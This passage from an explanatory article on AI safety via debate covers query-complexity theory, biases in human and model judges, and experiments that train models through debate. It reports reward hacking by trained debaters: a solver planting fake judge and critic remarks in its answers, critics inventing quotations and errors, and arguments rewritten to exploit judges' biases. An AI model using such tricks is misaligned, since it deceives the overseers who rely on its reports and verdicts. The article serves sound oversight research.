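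### How little the judge has to read

The theory is much more hopeful. In a February 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, or yes-or-no values, that a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. The debaters may write as much as they like, since only the bits the judge reads count toward this number. With the paper's method, a judge can check a million-step calculation by reading 23 bits.

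Suppose an alarm should sound when at least two of three sensors, A, B and C, detect smoke. A computer could decide this in four steps:

1. Do A and B both detect smoke?
2. Does at least one of A and B detect smoke?
3. Is the answer to step 2 yes, and does C detect smoke?
4. Is the answer to step 1 or step 3 yes?

A and C detect smoke and B doesn't, so the correct answers to the four steps are no, yes, yes and yes. Alice claims that the alarm should stay silent. The rules make her answer every step, and her last answer has to be no to match her claim. She writes no, yes, no, no. Her fourth answer follows from her first and third, but her third is wrong, and Bob points to it.

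Naming one of four steps takes two bits. The judge reads those two bits, then Alice's answer to step 3 and the two values it depends on, her answer to step 2 and the reading from sensor C. Both values are yes, so step 3 should be yes too, but Alice answered no. The judge has read five bits and knows that Alice is wrong. Moving the mistake wouldn't have helped her, because a false final answer always leaves at least one step that doesn't follow from the values before it.

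Here the judge could more easily have read the three sensors. Debate saves the judge reading when the calculation is longer. For a calculation with s steps, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, so doubling the number of steps adds only one bit to that limit.

| Steps in the calculation | Most bits the judge reads |
|---|---|
| 4 | 5 |
| 1,024 | 13 |
| About a billion | 33 |

Debate can settle some problems that have no calculation short enough for Alice to write out. For these, Alice and Bob first hold an ordinary debate with many turns. Alice then writes down every step that a careful judge would take to evaluate that debate, and Bob points to one of them. The real judge checks only that step.

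Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that no debate can do much better. A judge who reads 10 bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can look at no more than 1,023 different places across all possible debates. If the right answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must look at each of those bits in at least one possible debate, which requires reading about 20 bits per debate. Letting the judge choose places at random and make occasional mistakes lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

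The capability gap hardly matters in this result. As in the 2018 theorem, the debaters are all-powerful and play optimally, and the judge only has to follow a pointer and check one small operation. The amount a judge can read therefore does not limit debate in principle. But the judge must never make a mistake. If each debate required reading 23 bits, a judge who misread one bit in a hundred would make at least one error in about a fifth of debates, and a single error can reverse the verdict.

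The proof also requires Alice, Bob and the judge to agree beforehand on the exact list of steps. Nobody has such a list for deciding whether a drug trial was well designed. A human judging a debate about that question reads sentences, and one sentence may take years of training to understand. The number of bits the judge reads doesn't measure how hard the text is to understand.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues list several of these limits as open problems. They don't know whether debates between real language models need as little reading as the theory predicts, or whether the bound survives when the debaters have limited computing power. They also ask what changes when the judge is a language model whose workings the debaters can't inspect, and when some steps depend on human values. Engels and colleagues got their results in this less idealized setting, where the judge has to read and understand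 a whole transcript.

### Yudkowsky and Irving on superintelligence

If the debaters were superintelligent, meaning much better than people at almost everything, the gap between them and a human judge would be larger than any experiment can reproduce today. At the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving debated whether people can align such systems. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, provides the text of the 90-minute exchange, much of which concerned scalable oversight. Irving was by then chief scientist of Resolution, a new research organisation that works on aligning superintelligence.

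Yudkowsky and Irving began by taking turns to state beliefs that the other might reject, holding a hand higher the more they disagreed. Yudkowsky expected that current human institutions, or any that closely resemble them, would be unable to align superintelligence. Irving signalled strong disagreement. Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions as well as methods, so a protocol that works in theory wouldn't be enough to refute it. Developers would also have to carry out the protocol correctly, possibly while racing their competitors.

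Irving had helped to set out the case for debate a year earlier. Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe what a developer would have to show in order to rely on debate for a superintelligent system. They argue that debate can solve outer alignment, the problem of rewarding a model for what its developers actually want, if three other things are in place:

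- Exploration guarantees, meaning some assurance that training has tried enough of the possible strategies. Otherwise a model might settle on poor arguments because it never came across better ones.
- A solution to obfuscated arguments.
- Good human input, since the method builds on what people say about the simplest questions.

This claim is more careful than saying that debate works for superintelligence. It divides a very hard problem into parts that researchers can study separately, and the protocols of 2025 and 2026 attempt to solve the second part. None of the conditions depends directly on the size of the gap between the debaters and the judge. If they all held, a judge could in principle supervise debaters of any ability, as in query complexity theory.

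Yudkowsky's older criticism of amplification, that fixing one difficulty tends to make another worse, applies to a list like this. Prover-estimator debate rejects true answers that lack a stable argument, so a developer could end up with a safe method that can't reward some of the most useful work. But researchers found this limitation by working out the protocol in detail, which is the kind of progress Irving's approach depends on. This progress doesn't show that the remaining parts can be solved in time.

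In an interview with Tom Reed for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving described the plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for superintelligence as character training, some version of scalable oversight (the group of methods that includes debate) and a lot of monitoring. Character training tries to give a model stable values and habits. If these safeguards fail for different reasons, debate doesn't have to be reliable enough to ensure safety by itself, but combining them helps little if one very capable model can defeat them all in the same way.

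In November 2026, Paul Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow down. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope, in Patel's summary, is that AI systems will find a solution while they are improving rapidly. People would then have to judge that solution when the gap between their abilities and those of the AI systems was growing fastest.

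### The gap at the end of 2026

In some fields, models are already ahead of the best human experts. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released new results on 372 mathematical problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even a good approximate answer is hard to compute. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for many years towards a proof of the conjecture, found the paper "impossible to read" without AI help. She asked OpenAI's Astra model what one central component was supposed to guarantee, and it assembled the answer from claims scattered through the paper. This is roughly what a judge has to do in debate and amplification, using a model's help to follow work they couldn't follow alone. The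 proof also came with a version that a computer had checked in Lean, so nobody had to understand it to know that it was correct. A judge assessing a research plan, or an argument that a new model is safe, has no such checker and has to depend on the explanation.

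## How human and machine judges go wrong

Debate rewards models according to the judge's verdict, so if the judge picks a false answer, training rewards the dishonest debater, even if the honest one exposed every flaw in that answer. Systematic mistakes are the most dangerous, because a debater can learn what triggers them. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists possible sources of such mistakes in people, including prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots.

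### Judges who start with the wrong belief

People often have an opinion before a debate begins. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), María Victoria Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct such opinions. They wrote questions about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and nuclear fusion.

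Each participant first chose between two general claims, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that fly faster than sound. About half chose the false one. The participant then chose between two specific statements, in this example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it paid for research into them and gave up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated these statements for three rounds, in turns of up to 100 words, and the participant answered again. In the consultancy version, a single copy argued for one statement, and the participant could question it.

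The researchers kept responses from 507 people, spread over five experiments. The main comparison uses 172 of them:

| | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

After consultancy, people abandoned right answers about as often as wrong ones, as they would if they followed a consultant who was right half the time. After debate, they abandoned 35% of their wrong answers and only 11% of their right ones. Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate. Debate raised it from 58 to 68.

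The gain of 16 points probably overstates the effect. The debate group started below 50%, so guessing at random after the debate would have raised its accuracy by almost nine points. Two other groups also answered before and after a debate, then discussed the question. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points during the debate, but neither rise was statistically significant. Across all three groups, 324 people went from about 48% right to 59%, so ten points is a better estimate.

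Debate did not fully overcome false beliefs. In the main debate group, accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% to 44% among people who began by believing the false general claim, which is still worse than guessing. After the debate, the researchers also asked 89 people a different question on the same topic to see whether the correction had spread. Accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate, but this was too close to chance to be conclusive.

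After a debate, people's more confident verdicts were more often correct. Keeping only the verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 raised accuracy from 61% to 75%, but discarded nearly three-quarters of them. A developer with plenty of debates might accept that loss.

### Why models gained less

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight language models.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
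|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only GPT-5.2's rise in accuracy and Gemma's fall were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's fall narrowly missed the threshold, and consultancy lowered its accuracy by a similar amount. People therefore gained more from debate than most models did, but Claude Sonnet 4 was still right far more often than they were, even after its accuracy fell.

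Much of the contrast may come from how accurate the judges were before the debate. Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned 17 of its 162 right answers, or 10%, about the same rate as the people, but it had many more right answers to lose. If people had started at 85% accuracy and changed their minds at the rates in the first table, they would have fallen to about 81%. Claude Sonnet 4 would have risen to about 47% if it had started at 41% and kept its own rates. The rates might be different on easier or harder questions, but the calculation shows that debate can raise or lower a judge's accuracy depending on how much the judge already knows.

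Starting accuracy doesn't fully explain the results. GPT-5.2 started out about as accurate as Claude Sonnet 4, but it corrected 13 of its 30 mistakes and abandoned only 2 of its 168 right answers. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 5 of its 28 mistakes. The researchers suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to the debaters to need their help, while the small open models were too weak to evaluate the arguments. The first suggestion doesn't explain GPT-5.2's success.

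To give models more room to improve, the researchers instructed them to hold either the true or the false general belief, which lowered their average starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised accuracy from 50% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 54% to 61% for GPT-4o, but barely changed it for the other three large models. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told each model both to answer from its assigned point of view and to change its mind if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that kept the wrong answer may have been following the first instruction rather than misjudging the debate.

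The small models had a simpler problem. They favoured whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 68% and 27%. Stronger judges are less prone to this but not immune. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the model MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the two answers.

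### When the judge knows what the model thinks

The people in these debates did not know which statement Claude Opus 4.5 itself considered true. Someone supervising a capable model often knows its answer and has good reason to expect it to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied whether people can still catch such a model's mistakes in *Confirmation bias* (2025).

The researchers asked 192 people one question each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave an answer, chatted with GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and then answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. When the researchers had asked it directly, it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Half of the participants also read model-written arguments for both answers before the chat, much like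 a debate in which neither side replies.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before the chat | 55% |
| People after the chat, without the two arguments | 69% |
| People after the chat, with the two arguments | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

Chatting with the model helped, but people would have done at least as well by accepting its answer every time. Reading both arguments gave no clear overall advantage, but it made people less inclined to move towards the model's answer, and they were more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. That result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs replicating. Kenton and colleagues had found a similar advantage in open debate.

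People answered correctly 72 times when the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these cases, they had got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from what it told them, or both. In another 20, they didn't need to do either because the model changed to the right answer during the chat. Offering a bonus for good questioning had no detectable effect.

In a second study, people read long answers by GPT-4 and could check them online. Half also received guidance from the model on how to check. After their research, both groups were more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. Looking for evidence is therefore not enough if people mostly find, or notice, evidence for what they already expect.

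Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model had outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. The human-model teams may have succeeded partly because people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, so it will help less as models improve.

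These experiments did not test full debate, because nobody answered the model's arguments. But they provide a baseline that many debate experiments lack, which is simply agreeing with the model. A form of oversight should beat that baseline, which is hard to do when the model is usually right.

### Arguments designed to exploit bias

Carro and colleagues told their debaters to be persuasive but did not design arguments around particular weaknesses in the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) designed such arguments in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They used four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had most often blamed. The judge had not read the story.

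The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit one of four biases:

- Anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes first.
- Verbosity bias, the tendency to prefer longer arguments.
- Fallacy oversight, the failure to notice faulty reasoning. The rewritten speeches used seven fallacies, such as offering a false choice between two options.
- Pro-jargon bias, the tendency to trust technical or legal language that adds nothing.

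Each story had one original debate and 16 rewritten ones, eight that helped the culprit's accuser and eight that helped the innocent suspect's accuser. 369 people each judged one debate. The rewriting shifted their verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the separate biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone.

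Before showing the rewritten debates to people, the researchers tested each one on six language models. They kept it only if at least one model switched to the side using the trick and none switched away. Otherwise, they generated another version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of tricks that had already worked on a model, and do not measure how often an ordinary debate would mislead people. The result is still relevant because training would also search for arguments that work on the judge, and the tricks selected here using models also worked on people who had no part in the selection.

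A more serious limitation is that the opponent could not respond to the trick. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so nobody pointed out the fallacies or told the judge to ignore the jargon. This isolates the effect of style, but it removes the rebuttals that are supposed to protect the judge. Only one side used the trick in each debate, so the experiment also can't show whether the effects would cancel out if both sides used it.

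An opponent who exposed the trick might help judges. People who correctly identified the manipulated side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But only 30% of the people who judged a manipulated debate identified that side. The researchers asked about bias after the verdict, so some people may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. People whose written explanations focused on physical evidence had chosen correctly 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges checklists that direct them to the evidence, but they did not test this.

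People were also right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that accuser spoke second. The difference could come from the stories rather than the speaking order, because the culprit's accuser always went first in two of the stories and second in the other two.

Model judges are open to persuasion too. According to Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, researchers had 20 AI systems decide legal cases argued by models of different strengths. The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, and 90% in the most uneven contests. A judge has to be somewhat persuadable, since one that no argument could move would gain nothing from debate. Debaters in self-play are also equally skilled in general, unlike the advocates in that test. The danger is an argument that works only because of a flaw in the judge and is more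 useful to the side defending the false answer.

### Steering the debate towards the judge's mistakes

In recursive debates, the judge decides only the small question that the debaters end on. A judge who answers 99% of these questions correctly would be wrong 1% of the time if the debate ended on one at random. But if a liar can steer the debate towards the kind of question that this judge gets wrong, the judge could be wrong nearly every time despite this high average accuracy.

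According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the theory, systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata examine this problem in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (June 2026). Carro and colleagues' summary also says that diverse juries might reduce the risk, but a jury needs to be right about the claims a dishonest debater could steer it towards, not only about typical ones.

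A jury, like a vote among copies of a model in amplification, can correct independent errors but not shared ones. If three judges are each right with probability p and err independently, their majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. Diverse judges help if they misunderstand different claims, because a liar then has to find a claim that fools most of them.

Models often make the same errors. A formula in *SLMJury* (2026) implies that K judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ are equivalent to about K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are equivalent to about two. The best three-model jury in that study judged 89.61% of answers correctly, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single model outperformed the whole panel because the weaker judges' similar votes diluted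 its verdict.

### Voting and discussion

In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, accuracy rose most after debate when the researchers combined people's votes. They formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. The majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were statistically significant.

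Majority voting pushes accuracy further from 50% in whichever direction it already leans, so these gains don't mean that groups learn more from debate than individuals do. By the formula above, if debate raises each person's accuracy from 45% to 58%, the majority's accuracy rises from about 43% to 62%, very close to the observed result. The researchers also formed the groups after collecting the answers, so the group result is a reanalysis of the same people's answers, not a separate test.

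Discussion did not noticeably improve human judges' accuracy. After reading a debate, people talked in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another version, each person talked with two language models that argued for opposite sides. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but this increase could easily be due to chance.

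The researchers built panels of model judges from copies of Claude Sonnet 4, instructing some to hold the true general belief and others the false one. Neither voting nor increasing the panel from three judges to seven produced a significant improvement. When two of three judges held the false belief, the panel voted correctly 12% of the time both before and after the debate. Voudouris, Witte and Akata warn about this kind of shared error, although in this experiment the researchers' instructions created it.

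Discussion among these copies led them to conform. After the debate, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. Minority judges who held the true belief abandoned a correct answer more often than those who held the false belief adopted the correct one. Forcing the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

Panels that mixed different models did better. With seven judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and minority judges now moved towards the correct answer more often than away from it. This gives some support to diverse juries, but the researchers had also given the judges different personal backgrounds, such as religion and political party, so they can't tell which kind of diversity helped. They did not test voting in these mixed panels. However, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*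 found that combining models from different families did not make their errors independent when they all received the same prompt.

None of these juries faced a debater looking for their weak points. The debaters in the experiments by Carro and colleagues defended statements the researchers assigned, and could not steer towards a claim that most of the jury would misjudge. The results show how juries perform on a fixed set of questions, so the main theoretical benefit of diversity remains untested.

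## What happens when models are trained to win debates

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train models, but most later experiments only prompted models to argue. Training tests a judge much harder than prompting does, because a prompted model only makes the arguments it already tends to make. Suppose a model uses a misleading trick in one debate out of a thousand, and the trick nearly always works on the judge. A study of a few hundred prompted debates would probably miss it. In training, each success makes the trick a little more likely, until it may appear in almost every debate.

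Training also changes what researchers need to measure. A developer would normally use the trained model's answers without holding a debate, so the most important measure is whether those answers have improved. Experiments with prompted models mostly measure the judge's accuracy instead. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters in 2024, but they told each one which answer to defend, so training couldn't teach it to choose better answers.

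### Alice, Bob and a frozen judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on training a model through debate with nothing hidden from the judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, didn't learn during the experiment, and it got 66.7% of the test problems right on its own. The model being trained, from the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash class, started slightly below that score but soon passed it.

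The model plays both sides. As Alice, it writes a solution, and as Bob, it writes a critique of that solution. Each player reasons in private first, and the other player and the judge see only the finished text. The judge then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct, to reduce the effect of chance. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob gets the rest. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she earns 0.75 and he earns 0.25. The model trains as Alice on about half of the examples and as Bob on the rest.

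The researchers compared this with two simpler kinds of training. In one, Alice wrote solutions for the same judge without Bob. In the other, a program compared her final answer with the correct one, which shows roughly how well the model could do with a judge that never made mistakes.

### Measuring the judge

To see whether the judge was being fooled, the researchers tracked its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). This is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth, and −1 for one that is always wrong. Let a be the number of right answers the judge accepts, b the wrong answers it rejects, c the wrong answers it accepts, and d the right answers it rejects. Then:

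MCC = (a × b − c × d) / √((a + c)(a + d)(b + c)(b + d))

Here is an invented example with 100 solutions, of which 70 are right both before and after training:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Alice's average reward | Judge accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 0.80 | 80% | 0.49 |
| After training | 70 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.97 | 73% | 0.27 |

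Alice's reward has risen by a fifth because the judge now accepts nearly every solution, not because Alice has learned any mathematics. The judge's accuracy falls only modestly, since most solutions are correct, but its MCC falls by almost half. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC during training as the sign of reward hacking.

### Training with and without a critic

Without Bob, the judge's MCC fell steadily. Alice learned to insert fake remarks from the judge or Bob into her solutions. About 90% of her solutions contained them 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

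In one of the problems, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on top of a secretary's pile during the day, in that order, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders might the secretary type the remaining letters in the afternoon? Alice assumed that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and is typed first. Each of the first seven letters is either still in the pile or not, so she answered 2⁷, or 128.

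But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss might deliver it partway through the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of k + 1 places in the order or be missing from it. Adding up the cases for every possible set of remaining letters gives 704 orders. The judge accepted Alice's answer of 128. Alice had written "Easy win" in her solution and claimed that the judge would find the logic clean and that Bob couldn't find flaws, although nobody played Bob.

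With Bob in the game, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. Her solutions also lacked the fake remarks, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

| How Alice was trained | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.63% |
| Judge and critic | 74.74% |
| Correct answers | 77.30% |

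The critic raised peak accuracy from 72.63% to 74.74%, a gain of 2.11 percentage points. Correct answers raised it to 77.30%, a gain of 4.67 points. Debate therefore recovered about 45% (2.11 / 4.67) of the accuracy Alice lost by having a fallible judge.

That percentage is uncertain because it comes from few training runs: three without a critic, four with one, and only one on the correct answers. The researchers put the lower end of the likely range for that last run's score at 75.85%. If that were the true ceiling, the same gain of 2.11 points would be 66% of the gap. They also calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent.

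The lasting accuracy matters more than the extra two points because the researchers used the correct answers to find each run's peak, which a developer without those answers couldn't do.

Bob's later critiques mainly pointed to steps that Alice had skipped or failed to justify, or quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles seldom won him a majority of the votes. In one problem, Alice had to find the smallest value of an expression involving three positive numbers, and her answer relied on a value that no three positive numbers could produce. Bob explained this in under 100 words. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed with him and rejected the solution.

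Two simpler remedies failed. In one, the judge saw two solutions side by side and picked the better one, but Alice learned to exploit this judge even faster. In the other, Alice had to write her solution in short numbered steps, which lowered her peak accuracy and didn't prevent the later decline. Debate also has drawbacks. The researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and Alice took longer to reach her peak because only half of the examples trained her.

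### A weaker judge and a third turn

Kenton and colleagues then widened the capability gap by weakening the judge. They turned off its private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than fifty words, so it could rarely solve the problems itself. They also tested a longer debate in which Alice replied to Bob's critique.

This judge was easier to fool in every format, but debate still helped. Its MCC held up best when Alice could reply, less well with only a critique, and worst with no critic. Alice's accuracy followed the same order. With the reply, she came close to the accuracy she had reached under the stronger judge with only a critique, so the extra turn made up for part of the judge's weakness. Early tests with the stronger judge showed no benefit from the reply, probably because one critique was enough to keep its verdicts reliable.

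The debates disappointed the researchers. Bob mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or claiming that she had misread the problem, often in bold or capital letters. When Alice could reply, she used the same style against him. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics in these longer debates than when it saw only Bob's critique.

### Instructing the players to mislead

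In another experiment, the researchers told Alice to give a wrong but convincing answer. At first she complied, though sometimes clumsily; one solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training went on, she began to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly, and her peak accuracy was close to what it had been with ordinary instructions. This happened with and without a critic, but the judge's verdicts again stayed reliable for longer with a critic.

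The researchers also told both players to mislead the weakened judge. Alice still learned to solve the problems, but Bob kept inventing arithmetic errors and the judge kept believing him. This is probably because a correct solution is usually Alice's easiest way to win, while Bob wins only if the judge rejects the solution, so he would lose by being honest about a correct one.

The researchers call this a relatively mild test. Training can easily override an instruction in a prompt, but a hidden goal that a model acquired in earlier training might persist.

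### Keeping the critic from taking over

Bob had an incentive to attack everything, and at first he won almost every debate with long critiques. The researchers solved this by setting limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reducing the reward when a debater exceeded them. Accuracy was similar under all three limits, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. The researchers think models trained through debate will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

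Telling Bob to be honest didn't work. His standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions and criticise only errors that changed the answer. He often conceded early in training, but rarely did by the end. A version of Bob instructed to present the strongest case against Alice ended up behaving the same way.

A word limit may also work poorly for the tasks where people need debate most, such as checking a long research report, because a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

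To find out what was limiting Bob, the researchers trained him separately, using the correct answers. When they rewarded him for saying whether a solution was right, he learned to do it fairly well. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. Bob could therefore recognise errors but had difficulty convincing the judge of them. The judge may have been too inconsistent for him to learn from, or too unlikely to change its initial verdict.

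### A critic that exploited the judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who ran a similar experiment with open models. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B proposed and criticised solutions to competition problems, and a weaker model judged them. The proposer's accuracy rose, but so did judge hacking. The critic learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emphatic language. In longer debates, it would first agree that a solution looked correct, then call it wrong in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. As a result, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

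The proposer was able to improve while the verdicts got worse because this kind of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same problem and favours those that score above average. Suppose the critic is so persuasive that the judge accepts only 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. The verdicts are nearly useless, but a correct solution is still five times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so training pushes the proposer towards correct solutions. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected every solution, the proposer would have nothing to learn from.

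A developer who wants only good answers might accept a dishonest critic. But when the same model writes both the answers and the criticism, it has practised deceiving a judge. The mathematics experiments didn't test whether that habit carries over to other work. Kenton and colleagues list the effect of debate training on deception as a question for future research.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

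Training runs are expensive, and a poor result may be the fault of the debate rules or of the training settings. Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment therefore looked for a substitute, which they describe in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). They extended best-of-N sampling to both sides of a debate:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions to a problem and 50 critiques of each solution.
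2. A weaker judge reads each solution with each critique and gives the probability that the solution is correct.
3. For each solution, the researchers calculate the average score it would get if the critic drew m critiques at random and used the most damaging one.
4. They then calculate which solution the proposer would choose if it drew n solutions at random and kept the one with the highest score from step 3.

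Nobody has to carry out the random draws. If there are N solutions, ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), the chance of choosing the one with rank r is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With one draw, each of 50 solutions has a 2% chance of being selected. With ten draws, the top-ranked one has an 18% chance and the one ranked 25th has about a 0.03% chance. Raising n therefore simulates training the proposer to please the judge, and raising m simulates training the critic. For each problem, adding 20 replies to each critique took about 52,500 model calls and cost around $500, so the study covered only 28 problems.

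On programming problems, when solutions were chosen to please the judge, the proposer won more often but was right less often. Adding a critic reversed this, and a reply from the proposer raised accuracy further. On visual puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points even without a critic. On mathematical proofs written in Lean, a critic reduced the harm from pleasing the judge, but the proposer's reply lowered accuracy. Giving the proposer more room to think helped more than debate on the Lean proofs, but less on the other two tasks.

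Making the critic stronger barely helped on any of the tasks. A critic that used its first attempt did about as well as one that chose the most damaging of ten. In a follow-up to the post, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while choosing the most damaging critique helped little in most settings. Some of the apparent benefit of competition may therefore come from asking for several opinions.

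A stronger critic did help on some programming problems, mainly by finding inputs that broke the program. In one problem, the program must calculate the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point in a tree with N branches of length M. The proposer guessed the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1). A weak critic tested it on two branches of length one, where the formula gives 6, and wrongly concluded that 6 was correct. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critic tested the same case and said the answer should be 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

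The formula is wrong, but the critic also made an arithmetic error. The walker takes one step to reach the first end, one to return to the middle, and three more on average to reach the other end, which makes five. The judge reached the right verdict because of this flawed critique, and a score based only on verdicts would reward it in full.

### Why the results differ

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
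|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Method | Training | Training | Choosing the best of many attempts |
| Tasks | Hard competition mathematics | Easier competition mathematics | Code, visual puzzles, Lean proofs |
| Effect on the answers | Higher accuracy that lasted | Higher accuracy | Mostly higher accuracy with a critic |
| Effect on the judge | Stayed reliable for longer | Rejected more correct answers | Less overfitting to the judge on code and Lean |

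All three studies found that a critic can improve the answers, but their results differ on whether the judge stays reliable and whether the critic needs training.

The difficulty of the problems may explain part of the first disagreement. According to Kenton and colleagues, the Qwen model had nearly mastered its problems before training began. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (short pieces of text). If 90% of solutions are right, a critic has a real error to report in only one debate out of ten, and in the other nine it can win only by inventing one. Harder problems produce more real errors, so honest criticism wins more often.

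The judges also differed. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite worked through the mathematics before voting and usually wasn't misled by Bob's quibbles. When the researchers prevented it from doing this, Bob turned to bluffing and the judge often believed him, much as the weaker judge did in the study by Wells and colleagues. The order of speaking is less likely to explain the different results. A critic who speaks last can make claims that nobody answers, but Bob also spoke last in the main Google DeepMind experiment, where the judge did well, probably helped by the word limits. Because the two studies differed in all these ways at once, they can't show which difference mattered most.

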